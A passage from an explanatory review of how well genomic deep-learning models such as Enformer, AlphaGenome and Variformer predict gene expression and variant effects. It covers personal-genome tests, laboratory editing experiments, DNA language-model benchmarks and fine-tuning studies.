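Since h cannot be negative, a negative score means that ρ is also negative and at least as far below zero. Enformer's score of −0.49 for *GSTM3* implies a ρ of −0.49 or lower. If nearby DNA accounted for half the variance in that gene's expression, ρ would be about −0.69. When the score is negative, measurement noise makes the model's error look smaller than it is.

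Chance can also produce a negative score, but not one that far below zero in a sample of 839 people. If a model's predictions were unrelated to expression, its scores would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.035. Enformer's score for *GSTM3* is about fourteen standard deviations below zero.

Huang and colleagues tested the low-heritability explanation more directly. If weak genetic signals caused the wrong directions, the errors should be rarer at genes with strong eQTLs. Those genes had stronger correlations, both positive and negative, but were no more likely to have positive ones. Correlations were slightly higher where the strongest eQTL lay close to the start of the gene, but many of those genes also had strongly negative correlations.

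The formula does depend on the remainder being unrelated to the predictions, and there are two ways in which that could fail.

Ancestry could confound these tests. If a laboratory had handled the Yoruba and European samples differently, for example, measured expression might differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to DNA. Any variant more common in one group would then correlate with that difference, and a model could get a negative score without being wrong about the variant. This is hard to exclude for individual genes. But PrediXcan was tested on the same people and expression measurements in the ROSMAP test, and none of its significant predictions correlated negatively with measured expression, so such artefacts probably explain few of Enformer's 195 reversals.

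The other involves variants that the researchers left out. The personal sequences that Huang and colleagues built had no insertions or deletions (indels). Suppose an omitted indel raises a gene's expression by 2 units, and people nearly always inherit it together with a single-letter variant that lowers expression by 0.1. A model that correctly predicted the −0.1 would get a strongly negative score, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the predicted effect. The same could happen if the causal variant lay outside the model's window. A strongly negative score therefore doesn't by itself prove that a model found the causal variant and reversed its effect.

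Indels do not seem to matter much in practice, though. Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, also used the Geuvadis data and built personal sequences from single-letter variants alone. They found no relation between the number of indels near a gene and how well models predicted its expression. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, compared predictions from all variants with predictions from single-letter variants only. Using only single-letter variants slightly reduced performance on the more heritable of two gene sets and caused no detectable drop on the less heritable one.

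DNA certainly doesn't determine all the differences in gene expression between people. Li and colleagues had measurements of how open the DNA was in the cells of 94 of the Geuvadis donors. For each gene, they added up the openness of the surrounding 64,000 letters and compared the total with expression in 44 people. This crude sum ignores the DNA sequence, yet its mean correlation with expression was 0.14. It was most competitive at genes where common nearby variants predicted little. Some of what it picks up is presumably the state of the cells at the time, which no model could read from a genome. That limits how accurate sequence models can be, but it doesn't explain why they do so much worse than a linear equation with the same limit.

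### How much of the cross-gene score comes from silent genes

The cross-gene score may also be less impressive than it looks. In any tissue, many genes are almost silent and others are clearly active. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that recent models score highly overall largely because they can tell these two groups apart. Reported performance was better for datasets in which the genes split more clearly into the two groups. The models were worse at predicting differences in level among active genes, which are the differences that matter in disease.

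An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half the genes are off, with an average log expression of 0, and half are on, with an average of 4. The standard deviation within each group is 1. A model that sorts every gene correctly and predicts one value for each group has a correlation with expression of 2/√5, or 0.89, even though it predicts none of the differences within either group. If it sorts only 80% of the genes correctly, the correlation is still about 0.54. If the two averages are 0 and 1 instead, even perfect sorting gives a correlation of only 0.45.

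This can't fully explain the scores of 0.55 and 0.58 in the 2023 studies, because both groups had already removed many silent genes. Sasse and colleagues calculated their 0.58 on genes expressed in the brain, and Huang and colleagues used only genes with an eQTL, which a silent gene could not have. The filtering may be one reason Enformer scored lower in these studies than the 0.85 its developers reported, although the laboratory methods also differed.

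Zhang and colleagues also found that the published code for some models was inconsistent with the performance reported in the models' papers. They recommend that developers publish their evaluation code with version numbers.

### AlphaGenome on single variants

The models in the 2023 studies are now several years old, and AlphaGenome predicts the effects of single variants considerably better than they do. Avsec and colleagues tested it on fine-mapped eQTLs from GTEx against Borzoi, a model published in 2025 that takes about 524,000 letters of DNA as input and had previously performed best on this task.

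Their main measure of direction was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (auROC). This is the probability that the model predicts a higher value for a randomly chosen variant that raises expression than for a randomly chosen one that lowers it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Averaged over tissues, AlphaGenome scored 0.80 and Borzoi 0.75, so AlphaGenome puts one pair in five in the wrong order and Borzoi one in four. The auROC is not the percentage of variants whose sign the model predicts correctly. If a model predicted +3 for a variant that raises expression and +2 for one that lowers it, it would order them correctly but get the direction of the second wrong.

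A geneticist who can ignore weak predictions gets a fairly reliable direction of effect for more than twice as many variants from AlphaGenome as from Borzoi. Discarding the variants with the smallest predicted effects until 90% of the remaining predictions have the right sign leaves 41% of the eQTLs for AlphaGenome and 19% for Borzoi. AlphaGenome's predictions for the other 59% are too weak to meet that standard.

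AlphaGenome predicts the direction of a variant's effect much better than its size. Over 17,675 fine-mapped eQTLs, each a combination of a variant, a gene and a tissue, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50. When Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects, it fell to 0.10. The 0.50 correlation pools variants that raise expression with variants that lower it, so a model can achieve much of it by separating the two groups, just as it can get a high cross-gene score by separating silent genes from active ones. The 0.10 correlation may somewhat understate how well the model predicts size, because fine-mapping mostly finds variants with large effects, and a narrow range of true sizes lowers any correlation. Still, a model that has learned the causal mechanism should predict both size and direction, and on this evidence AlphaGenome has learned much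 more about direction.

Some of the gain seems to come from the random mutations in AlphaGenome's second training stage. When the team left them out, the auROC for direction fell by 0.06, slightly more than AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi. The targets in that stage come from earlier AlphaGenome networks, so the gain cannot come from new measurements. A plausible explanation is that different networks make different arbitrary errors about a mutation, and learning from many networks averages those errors out. That would fit Huang and colleagues' view that the wrong directions are largely noise.

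Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) independently tested AlphaGenome and Borzoi on blood samples from 668 African American, Caribbean Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people in *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*. On ordinary eQTLs within 3,000 letters of a gene's start, the two models predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50% to 55% of the time, and further away they did no better than chance. These results are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because an ordinary eQTL is often a variant that has no effect itself but sits near the causal one. The sign of a model's tiny predicted effect for such a variant is meaningless.

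Results were far better for variants that fine-mapping gave at least a 0.9 probability of being causal. For those within 3,000 letters of the gene's start, the rank correlation between AlphaGenome's predicted effects and the measured effects was 0.75 in African Americans and 0.80 in non-Hispanic whites. There were too few such variants to calculate a correlation for Caribbean Hispanics, and the other two correlations also come from small samples. AlphaGenome and Borzoi also agreed more often on these variants. In non-Hispanic whites, they predicted the same direction of effect for 81% of them, compared with about 60% of ordinary eQTLs at the same distance.

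Google DeepMind announced a successor in November 2026. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, reports that the new model predicts activity in individual cell types and doubles the share of causal eQTLs recovered in single-cell data at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten of its positive calls are correct. This evaluation also tests variants one at a time.

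### AlphaGenome on personal genomes

A personal genome is a harder test than a list of fine-mapped variants. Fine-mapping selects variants with clear effects and few closely linked neighbors. In a personal genome, every variant in the window contributes to the prediction, and one large, wrongly predicted effect can outweigh a correct one. Avsec and colleagues say they had not yet benchmarked AlphaGenome on personal genome prediction, which they call "a known weakness of models in this space".

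Shen (2025) did the first independent evaluation in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, a preprint written in August 2025, soon after AlphaGenome's first release. He used GTEx data on 300 genes from 953 people. To cover the full range of difficulty, he sorted genes into ten groups by how well a linear equation predicted their expression and drew 30 from each group. He then calculated a cross-individual score for each of the 3,430 usable combinations of gene and tissue.

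AlphaGenome's score was positive, meaning it got the direction right, for 2,459 of 3,430 combinations (72%). Enformer's was positive for 1,557 (45%). AlphaGenome's median correlation was 0.07 higher, and for some genes the correlation reversed. For *CUTALP* in lung tissue, it was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome.

These percentages count every score above or below zero, including many that may be indistinguishable from zero, whereas Enformer's 67% in the ROSMAP study covers only significant predictions. The 3,430 combinations are also far from independent, because a gene with one important variant can appear in many tissues, and a model that gets the direction of that variant's effect wrong will usually be wrong in all of them. Enformer's 45% is therefore better read as a lack of reliable skill than as a tendency to be wrong. AlphaGenome's 72% is uncertain for the same reasons,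 but both models were tested on the same genes and tissues, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure.

AlphaGenome still did worse overall than linear equations trained on people's own data, but it significantly outperformed them in 218 of the 3,430 combinations. In some of these, variants may interact in ways that a sum of separate effects cannot capture. Shen also tested a further set of genes, chosen because a non-linear method had beaten the linear one. For one of these genes, *ABI3*, AlphaGenome's correlation was about 0.45 and the linear equation's was slightly negative.

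Li and colleagues published a second independent test in July 2026, using the Geuvadis cell lines. AlphaGenome again performed best of the models trained only on the reference genome, but its correlations were modest. On 200 randomly chosen genes and 100 people, it made significant predictions in the right direction for 64 genes. The criterion was lenient, and random predictions would meet it for about 20 genes.

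For *HLA-DQA1*, an immune gene, Enformer scored −0.26 and AlphaGenome scored −0.15. With 100 people, scores vary by about 0.1 through chance, so AlphaGenome's true score could easily be zero. A score of zero would still be a failure at this gene, because the models that Li and colleagues trained on other people's expression of the gene all scored above 0.3.

On a separate set of 287 genes, linear equations averaged 0.22. AlphaGenome did better on the genes that the equations predicted well than on the others, as one would expect if it had learned some real regulatory effects, but it still scored well below the equations on those genes.

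Huang and colleagues had asked whether the models mispredict what a variant does to the DNA around it, or predict that correctly and then get the consequences for the gene wrong. AlphaGenome predicts how open the DNA is as well as how active the gene is, so Li and colleagues also compared its predictions of openness with measurements from the same people's cells. The mean correlation across individuals was only 0.17. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because measured openness is noisy and depends on more than DNA sequence. But the result suggests that at least some of the errors arise in predicting what variants do to the surrounding DNA, before any effect on the gene's expression.

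## Experiments that edit the DNA sequence

People differ at many positions near any gene, so when a model ranks their expression of it in the wrong order, the cross-individual score doesn't show which variant the model misjudged. Even when the order is right, the model may have relied on a non-causal variant near the causal one. An edit removes this ambiguity because it changes one piece of DNA and leaves the rest the same.

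Researchers can edit a DNA sequence in software, to see what a model's prediction depends on, or in cells, to see what the change does. Two laboratory methods supply most of the data. In a reporter assay, researchers copy a short stretch of DNA out of its normal place, attach it to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and compare versions that differ by known changes. In CRISPR interference, a guide molecule brings a repressor protein to an enhancer in its normal place, the protein switches the enhancer off, and researchers record which genes become less active. This method doesn't change the DNA sequence, so the nearest equivalent in software is to scramble the enhancer's sequence. In the most informative studies, researchers make the same change in software and in cells and compare the results.

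### Tracing wrong predictions to a few variants

Sasse and colleagues used software edits to find out why Enformer so often ranked people's gene expression in reverse order. They studied 256 genes for which the correlation between predicted and actual expression was above 0.2 or below -0.2. For each variant near a gene, they measured how much editing it into the sequence changed the prediction. They approximated each person's prediction as a weighted sum of the variants that person carried, and this approximation worked well for 95% of the genes.

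Very few variants drove the predictions. For 32% of the genes, a single "driver" variant dominated the predicted differences between people, and 85% of the genes had five drivers or fewer. The sequence around *GSTM3*, one of the reversed genes, contained 706 common variants, and two of them drove the predictions.

At genes that Enformer ranked backwards, the sign of each driver's predicted effect almost always disagreed with the sign of its eQTL slope, but the two signs agreed at genes that it ranked correctly.

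For a gene with one driver, this result follows almost by definition. If the prediction rises and falls with one variant, it correlates negatively with expression exactly when the variant's predicted effect and the slope have opposite signs. The more informative finding is that so few variants determine the sign of the correlation, because one effect predicted in the wrong direction is then enough to reverse it.

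The slopes also include the effects of linked neighbours. A driver that raises expression a little can have a negative slope if people usually inherit it with a variant that lowers expression a lot. Sasse and colleagues argue that a disagreement still strongly suggests an error in Enformer, whose predictions don't depend on linkage. Their argument is reasonable for the gene as a whole, but the error could be a missing effect at the neighbour rather than a reversed effect at the driver.

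*DDX11* is the counterexample. The correlation there was 0.85, and the one variant driving Enformer's predictions was the causal variant identified by fine-mapping. Because fine-mapping uses patterns of inheritance and Enformer uses only sequence, their agreement is good evidence that the model found a real effect, although Sasse and colleagues stress that such successes were rare.

They also looked at the letters around the drivers and found no enriched motif. If Enformer had been detecting real binding sites but treating activators as repressors, the same few motifs should have recurred at the mispredicted variants. Most drivers lay close to the start of the gene, and most were not part of a run of neighbouring letters that affected the prediction together, as the letters of a binding site would. Many of the errors therefore seem to reflect spurious sensitivity to single letters.

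### What Enformer learned about promoters

The same model, Enformer, looks much better in experiments on promoters. Karollus and colleagues reconstructed the sequences tested in published laboratory experiments in software, ran Enformer on each one, and compared its predictions with the laboratory measurements.

One reporter assay inserted 2,274 short promoter fragments, one at a time, at the same place in the genome of K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. Enformer's predictions correlated with the measured activity at 0.68. The same laboratory also placed binding sites for 133 transcription factors into two artificial promoters. This tests whether Enformer predicts the direction of an effect as well as its strength, because some factors activate transcription and others repress it. For these two promoters, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.73. A model that had learned only which motifs tend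 to occur in active genes could predict some of these results, but probably not this consistently in artificial promoters.

Enformer's success depended on the surrounding sequence, though. When the laboratory combined six core promoter motifs in different ways, Enformer predicted the results in two of five promoters, but its predictions did not correlate significantly with the results in the other three.

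In another experiment, the laboratory moved a motif called the TATA box, which helps to position the copying machinery, along four promoters. Enformer's predictions matched the measurements for two of the promoters, with a correlation of 0.9 for one of them. Expression from that promoter fell sharply, in both the cells and the model, when the TATA box was about 50 letters before the start of the gene. Karollus and colleagues repeated the shift in software with a blank stretch in place of the TATA box, and the prediction fell at the same position. Single-letter edits then showed that the prediction depended on the letters ATTGG, which belong to a different motif, the CAT box, that the inserted TATA box had probably overwritten. The original experimenters had not explained the drop, so the model's predictions led to a new and plausible hypothesis about mechanism.

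Single-letter changes were harder to predict. Other reporter assays had tested almost every possible substitution in 15 regulatory sequences, most of them promoters. Enformer's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.64 for the *LDLR* promoter and 0.3 for the *F9* promoter, both tested in liver-derived cells. Pooling the two sets of variants reduced the correlation to 0.1, because the ratio of predicted to measured effects differed greatly between the promoters. That difference may be partly an artefact of the assay, which used small rings of DNA instead of chromosomes. Even so, a predicted effect at one gene may not be comparable with the same number at another.

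### Distant enhancers

Enformer predicted enhancer strength far less accurately than promoter strength. Karollus and colleagues compared its predictions with results from a reporter assay that had paired a thousand promoter fragments with a thousand enhancer fragments in every combination. The correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.81 for promoters but only 0.14 for enhancers. Promoters accounted for 54% of the variation in the measurements and 90% of the variation in the predictions.

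The enhancers in that assay were right next to the promoters on rings of DNA, which is unlike anything in Enformer's training data. CRISPR interference avoids this problem by switching off enhancers in their normal places in the genome. Karollus and colleagues imitated two earlier CRISPR interference screens by shuffling each enhancer's sequence 25 times and averaging the change in Enformer's prediction. Switching off the median validated enhancer changed expression by about 20% in cells and about 4% in Enformer's predictions. For about 60% of the 385 genes with a validated enhancer, Enformer predicted no effect above 10% for any tested element.

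The screens detect large effects more easily than small ones, so the 20% figure probably somewhat overestimates a typical enhancer's effect. This bias is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, especially since the gap widened with distance from the gene. Enformer's predicted effects shrank roughly in inverse proportion to that distance, while the measured effects of validated enhancers did not.

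Avsec and colleagues reported in the original Enformer paper that the model's predictions drew on enhancers more than 20,000 letters away. Karollus and colleagues agree that its predicted effects are somewhat larger for validated enhancers than for other candidates at the same distance, but they find that these effects are very small. To recover half of the validated enhancers, a user would have to count every candidate with a predicted change above about 3%. The model can therefore be useful for ranking candidate enhancers even when its predicted effect sizes are badly wrong.

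Blanking out the outer parts of the input gave a similar result. With only the 1,001 letters around a gene's start, Enformer explained about two-thirds as much variance as it did with the full window. The outermost two-thirds of the window added about 1%, even though it contained roughly a quarter of the validated enhancers within reach.

Some preference for nearby DNA is correct. *Modeling nascent transcription from chromatin landscape and structure with CLASTER* argues that gene regulation is mostly local, partly because the frequency of contact between two stretches of DNA falls rapidly with the distance between them. Karollus and colleagues also found that most strong regulators are close to their genes. Sequences that merely resemble enhancers, however, are spread evenly, so the proportion of enhancer-like sequences that are unrelated to a gene rises with distance from it.

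This imbalance could explain the small predictions. Suppose that one in twenty distant candidates raises a gene's expression by 20% and the rest do nothing. A model that cannot tell them apart will minimise its squared error by predicting the average effect, 1%, for every candidate, even though this is wrong for each of them. More training on the reference genome would help only if it taught the model which enhancers act on which genes, and Karollus and colleagues expect that learning this will require new kinds of data.

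### AlphaGenome on enhancers, open DNA and a cancer gene

AlphaGenome takes in about five times as much sequence as Enformer. Its developers, Avsec and colleagues, tested it on a larger collection of CRISPR interference results, measuring how well it ranked validated enhancer-gene pairs above pairs that had failed validation. It did better than Borzoi, particularly for enhancers more than 10,000 letters from the gene. Without any training on the task, it came within 1% of a specialised model built for that task from the same kind of data.

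This test measures ranking, and a model can rank enhancers well while underestimating all their effects. The earlier evidence on Enformer had the same limitation. The developers report that AlphaGenome still underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers, and they list elements more than 100,000 letters away as an unsolved problem. Switching off an enhancer nearly always lowers expression, so these data are also a weak test for sign errors.

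AlphaGenome's best results on direction are for a more local effect, the change a variant makes to the openness of the DNA around it. For variants that fine-mapping had identified as causes of differences in openness among people of African ancestry, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.74. The correlation for size alone, ignoring direction, was 0.45. For causal eQTLs, which affect a gene's expression, the two correlations were 0.39 and 0.20. For variants that change the binding of the transcription factor SPI1, they were 0.55 and 0.12.

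These are associations from population studies, not laboratory edits, and fine-mapping favours variants with clear effects. That selection probably explains much of the gap between the correlation of 0.74 here and the 0.17 that Li and colleagues found for openness across whole personal genomes. Even so, AlphaGenome was trained on the reference genome, without these people's measurements, and a correlation of 0.74 would be very hard to reach unless the model had captured how letters affect local DNA.

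The developers' most detailed example is *TAL1*, a gene that causes a form of leukaemia when it is too active. One mutation, 7,500 letters from the gene, replaces a single C with ACG. Earlier laboratory work showed that the extra letters create a binding site for the transcription factor MYB and turn an inactive stretch of DNA into an enhancer. With this mutation, AlphaGenome predicted higher *TAL1* expression, more of the chemical marks found at active enhancers near the mutation, and fewer repressive marks near the start of the gene.

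In the normal sequence, no single-letter edit within 40 letters of the site affected the predicted expression of *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the prediction depended on the new MYB motif and on a second motif nearby whose role is unknown. Avsec and colleagues also found that the cancer mutations near *TAL1* raised predicted expression more than random insertions of the same length did, and that the difference was clearest in blood-forming and immune tissues.

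The controls rule out the possibility that any insertion at that position would raise the prediction. A model that relied only on which sequences usually accompany active genes would also be unlikely to treat three letters as a new enhancer. However, this evidence comes from one well-studied gene, selected by the developers, at which all the mutations act in the same direction.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) show in *Position* why readers should be cautious about selected examples. They surveyed 3,575 papers that used methods for explaining model predictions in genomics and related fields. Most reported only one to three successful explanations, and fewer than 3% tested their explanations in a laboratory. The three researchers also compared five such methods, including in silico mutagenesis, on DNA language models trained further to predict transcription factor binding. The methods often disagreed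 about which DNA letters mattered, with average rank correlations below 0.4.

The highlighted letters matched known binding sites better for some proteins than for others. The median overlap was above one half for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, but close to zero for SP1 and TBP. SP1 binds DNA rich in G and C, and TBP binds DNA rich in A and T, so the models may have predicted binding from the overall mix of letters without locating the site. In that case, the explanations could accurately describe models that had learned a shortcut.

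### New edits in cells

Two groups have since compared AlphaGenome with new laboratory data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, searched for variants that would lower the expression of *RHD*, the gene that determines Rh blood type. They then changed two sites in K562 cells with a base editor, a tool that chemically converts one DNA letter into another. Both edits lowered expression, and the edit for which AlphaGenome had predicted the larger drop lowered it more. The amount of the protein on the cells' surface changed in the same way.

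This experiment tests real edits at their natural location in the genome, which few studies do, but the test is small and easy. The sites are 12 bases apart, near the start of the gene, where many kinds of damage would lower expression. The editor also changed other bases nearby. The group picked variants with predicted decreases in expression, so a model that predicted a decrease for every change to a promoter would have predicted the direction equally well.

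A much larger reporter assay gave less favourable results. Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, tested almost 39,000 human variants in neurons grown from stem cells and found a statistically significant effect for only 1,018. When one of these variants was compared with a variant without a significant effect, both chosen at random, Enformer and AlphaGenome predicted a larger effect for the significant variant 57% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

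The scoring put both models at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged the size of the predicted change over all tissues and types of measurement, which dilutes any effect specific to neurons. Some variants without a significant result must also have real effects that the assay was too noisy to detect. In the most active quarter of the regulatory elements, where effects are easier to measure, the figure rose to about 72%. The test covered only whether a variant has an effect, not the direction of that effect.

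The team then used part of the assay's data to train a new output layer on AlphaGenome's existing internal representation of DNA. On variants left out of this training, the figure rose to 78%. It stayed between 75% and 86% when they compared only elements of similar activity, so the improvement did not come only from recognising active elements. AlphaGenome's representation therefore already contained much of the relevant information, but its standard outputs, at least as scored here, did not reveal it. This result is more encouraging about mechanism than the 57% to 58%, and it means that a low score on one output does not prove that a network has failed to learn the underlying features.

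### Testing language models on the position of a motif

Genomic language models assign probabilities to DNA sequences rather than predicting expression, but researchers can compare the probabilities of different sequences. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) makes such comparisons for promoters of the bacterium *E. coli*, whose rules biologists know unusually well. A common type of promoter has two six-letter motifs, TTGACA and TATAAT, about 17 letters apart. If a mutation weakens TATAAT, other elements can compensate, but only in the right positions, such as a stretch rich in A and T before TTGACA or the triplet TGT just before the weakened motif.

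The benchmark has 650 sequences, each 100 letters long, some natural and most synthetic. In the main comparison, 100 promoters have a weakened motif and 100 have the same weakened motif with both compensating elements. A model that has learned the rule should give the compensated promoters a higher probability, but a model could also do so because they contain more A and T. The benchmark therefore includes 50 scrambled controls, which contain the same letters as the compensated promoters but have the A- and T-rich stretch on the wrong side of TTGACA. Only a model sensitive to position should give the compensated promoters a higher probability than these controls.

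| Model | Genomes in the training data | Compensated promoter preferred to weakened one | Correct position preferred to scrambled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | human | 63% | 48% |
| Evo2-1B | bacteria and more complex organisms | 60% | 46% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, 500M version | human reference genome | 54% | 40% |
| GROVER | disputed; probably human | 52% | 52% |
| Caduceus | not stated | 49% | 42% |

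A model that guessed would score 50% on average in both columns. With 50 controls, its score would vary by about 7 percentage points, so none of the five models shows a clear preference about position. In the other column, only HyenaDNA's 63% differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple tests.

Cheng and Zhang traced that preference to the share of A and T in the sequence. HyenaDNA scored 62% both with the compensating stretch and with random letters that had the same share of A and T. With a stretch that was only 56% A and T, it scored 54%. In the three models they examined further, the probability the model assigned to a sequence rose with its A and T content, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96.

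They also report that Evo2 and Caduceus gave higher probabilities to promoters with the compensating stretch in the wrong place, and describe this as an inversion of biology. The evidence for an inversion is weak. The differences were 0.55 and 0.75 on a log scale, from 30 sequences per position. HyenaDNA's values had a standard deviation of about 4 in the same experiment. If the other two models varied as much, the standard error of each difference would be about 1, which is larger than either difference.

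A simple model with about 100 parameters preferred the correct position 98% of the time. Cheng and Zhang had written the rules of the promoter into it, so its score shows that the test is solvable, but not whether a model could learn those rules from training. A version without the positional rules scored 56%, close to the language models' scores.

The choice of species is a bigger problem. HyenaDNA and the tested version of the Nucleotide Transformer were trained on the human genome. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as a bacterial model, but the GROVER paper they cite is about the human genome, according to its title. They do not say which genomes Caduceus was trained on. At least two of the five models, and probably more, were therefore not trained on bacterial DNA. Their failure to apply a bacterial rule is weak evidence about whether they learned human ones, and human regulatory DNA depends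 much less on exact position.

Evo2 is the fairest test because its training data did include bacteria. It was also the only model to give clearly higher probabilities to intact natural promoters than to natural promoters with a weak motif. But it too showed no preference for the correct position in the synthetic promoters. This negative result comes from one model and one bacterial system.

Probability is an indirect measure of function because these models learn how common a sequence is, and a promoter can be rare and still work well. Evo2 could in principle represent the rule internally without its probabilities reflecting it, much as AlphaGenome's standard outputs missed information that the neuron study recovered.

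### Predictable DNA and regulatory DNA

The same difficulty affects studies that use language models to search for regulatory elements. A common method is to blank out an element near a gene and record how far the probability of the surrounding sequence falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that the element is important. Baranwal, Baranwal and Tandon (2026) tested this in *The Dark Regulome* with two language models, Caduceus and HyenaDNA, on 30,448 elements around 92 genes chosen for a study of brain tumours. For comparison, they ran Enformer on the same elements and recorded the change in predicted expression in brain tissue.

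The two language models had 76 elements in common among their top 100. Neither shared any with Enformer's top 100. Of the 76, 91% were transposable elements, sequences that have copied themselves around the genome many times. They averaged 1,168 letters in length. Enformer's top 100 were mostly promoters and nearby enhancers and averaged 292 letters.

A language model can easily predict the letters of transposable elements because the genome contains so many copies of them. Blanking one out causes a large fall in probability, whether or not the element regulates anything. Some transposable elements regulate genes, but this method cannot identify which. A simple formula with six inputs, including an element's length, type and distance from the gene, could pick out the tenth of elements that Caduceus ranked highest almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.985, compared with 0.818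 for Enformer.

Two models may therefore agree because they share a bias rather than because they have made the same discovery. Without Enformer, which was trained to predict laboratory measurements, the overlap of 76 elements would have looked like strong confirmation.

Baranwal and colleagues were less strict with two of their other findings. They report that elements matter only within about 10,000 letters of a gene and call this the one pattern that survived every check. But they scored the language models by averaging probabilities over the 10,000 letters on either side of the gene's start, so an element inside that window changes the average directly. With this window, nearby elements had 464 times the influence of distant ones. The ratio fell to 4.7 with a window of 20,000 letters, 1.2 with 50,000, and below 1 with the full sequence, so the boundary is probably a product of the scoring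 window.

Eight percent of each model's top 100 elements contained an eQTL for the right gene in brain tissue, over three times the share among elements chosen at random. But the random comparison did not match elements for length or distance from the gene, and long elements close to a gene would contain more eQTLs even if the models had learned nothing about regulation. The enrichment is therefore weak evidence of regulatory knowledge, particularly for the language models.

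### No mechanism, local mechanism or wrong signs

The laboratory data show that sequence-to-function models have learned some mechanism. Enformer's results on the 133 binding sites and AlphaGenome's on open DNA are too good to explain otherwise. The review *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* also reports that networks trained on protein binding have recovered motif-spacing rules that match earlier biochemical studies. The evidence that genomic language models have learned mechanism is much weaker, at least when researchers judge the models by the probabilities they assign.

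A second view is that the models capture the effects of nearby DNA but fail to integrate distant DNA. This fits the contrast between promoters and enhancers, but it doesn't explain why most of the variants behind Enformer's reversed predictions were close to the start of the gene, where the model should be most accurate. The size of the edit may be part of the reason. Enformer did well when an experiment inserted a whole motif or swapped a whole promoter, and less well when only one letter changed, which is the most common kind of difference between people.

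A systematic confusion of activators with repressors is unlikely to be the main reason models get the direction of an effect wrong. Enformer usually got the direction right for whole binding sites, and the variants that misled it mostly lay outside recognisable motifs. The cross-individual scores do give some support to the view that models find the right features and reverse their signs, because the scores are more consistent in strength than in direction.

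Neglecting distant DNA could itself cause a model to make reversed predictions. Suppose that a variant in a distant enhancer raises expression by 20% per copy, but the model predicts a rise of only 0.5%. A harmless variant near the promoter has no effect in cells, but the model predicts a 2% fall per copy. If the two variants are equally common and their copy numbers correlate at 0.8, the model's predictions will correlate at about −0.68 with the expression differences that the enhancer variant causes. The model predicts the right direction for the only variant that affects expression, but it tends to rank people in reverse order because its error near the promoter outweighs its estimate for the enhancer.

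This would explain why the drivers cluster near the starts of genes and rarely fall in motifs. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues found many reversed genes whose strongest eQTL was close to the start. At those genes, the problem is more likely how the model processes single letters of the promoter, which a longer window or better treatment of enhancers would not fix.

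## Retraining experiments with personal genomes

A model trained on a single reference genome cannot learn how DNA differences between people change a gene's expression, so several groups have retrained sequence-to-function models on hundreds of people's genomes, paired with each person's measured expression. Most used fine-tuning, which continues training an existing network on new data. The retrained networks predict expression in new people about as well as linear models do, but this accuracy does not extend to genes left out of the retraining.

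### Four test conditions

Each data point in these experiments comes from one gene in one person, and researchers can leave genes, people, or both out of the training data.

| | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| **Genes in the training data** | The model can repeat values it has memorised. | The model can reuse the effects it learned for variants at that gene. |
| **New genes** | The model needs rules that apply to other DNA, but may also use what it learned about these people. | The model needs rules that apply to other DNA. |

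A test on new people is easy if the model was trained on the same genes. People share most of their common variants, so a new person's DNA near a gene is largely a new combination of variants that were in the training data. Success shows that the model has learned associations that hold outside the training sample, which is useful, but PrediXcan can do this too.

When a model is tested on a gene that was not in its training data, almost every variant is new to it, so memorised variant effects don't help. The model has to predict each variant's effect from the surrounding DNA sequence, as a model that had learned the causal mechanism could. Testing on new people as well matters much less. However, a model might still use what it learned about people in the training data, such as their ancestry or a laboratory artefact that affected many of their genes at once, so the strictest test holds out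 both genes and people.

### New people, familiar genes

In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard fine-tuned Enformer to make a network called Variformer. They shortened Enformer's input to 49,152 letters and gave it a new output layer that predicts one number, a gene's expression in one tissue. Their main data covered 301 genes in blood samples from 670 GTEx participants. They trained on 80% of the people, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 10%.

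The penalty had two equally weighted parts. If *y* is a person's measured expression and ŷ the prediction, then for people *i* and *j*

penalty = ½ × average of (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½ × average of [(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)]²

The part of the loss that compares pairs of people penalises only errors in how they differ, so an error that is the same for everyone has no effect on it. Each training step used many people but a single gene, so the large differences between genes could not obscure the small differences between people.

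For people outside its training data, Variformer was about as accurate as an elastic net, with an average difference of 2.2 percentage points in the share of variance explained. Training on the same expression data with only the reference genome did not produce a similar improvement, so the gain came from the personal genomes. The gain also held in a different cohort, where networks trained on 742 ROSMAP participants predicted gene expression in the brains of 205 GTEx participants about as well as linear models did.

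Variformer also appears to fix Enformer's sign errors. For the 42 genes that Variformer predicted best, the researchers compared each variant's predicted effect with its weight in the linear equation. Among variants with weights above 0.05, the signs matched for 60.2% with Enformer and 97.4% with Variformer. This is weaker evidence about causes than it looks, because Variformer and the equation both predict these genes well, so their signs would rarely differ for the variants that matter most. Linkage disequilibrium may also lead the equation to give weight to a variant that has no effect itself but is near the causal one. Matching signs would then show only that Variformer has learned the same association.

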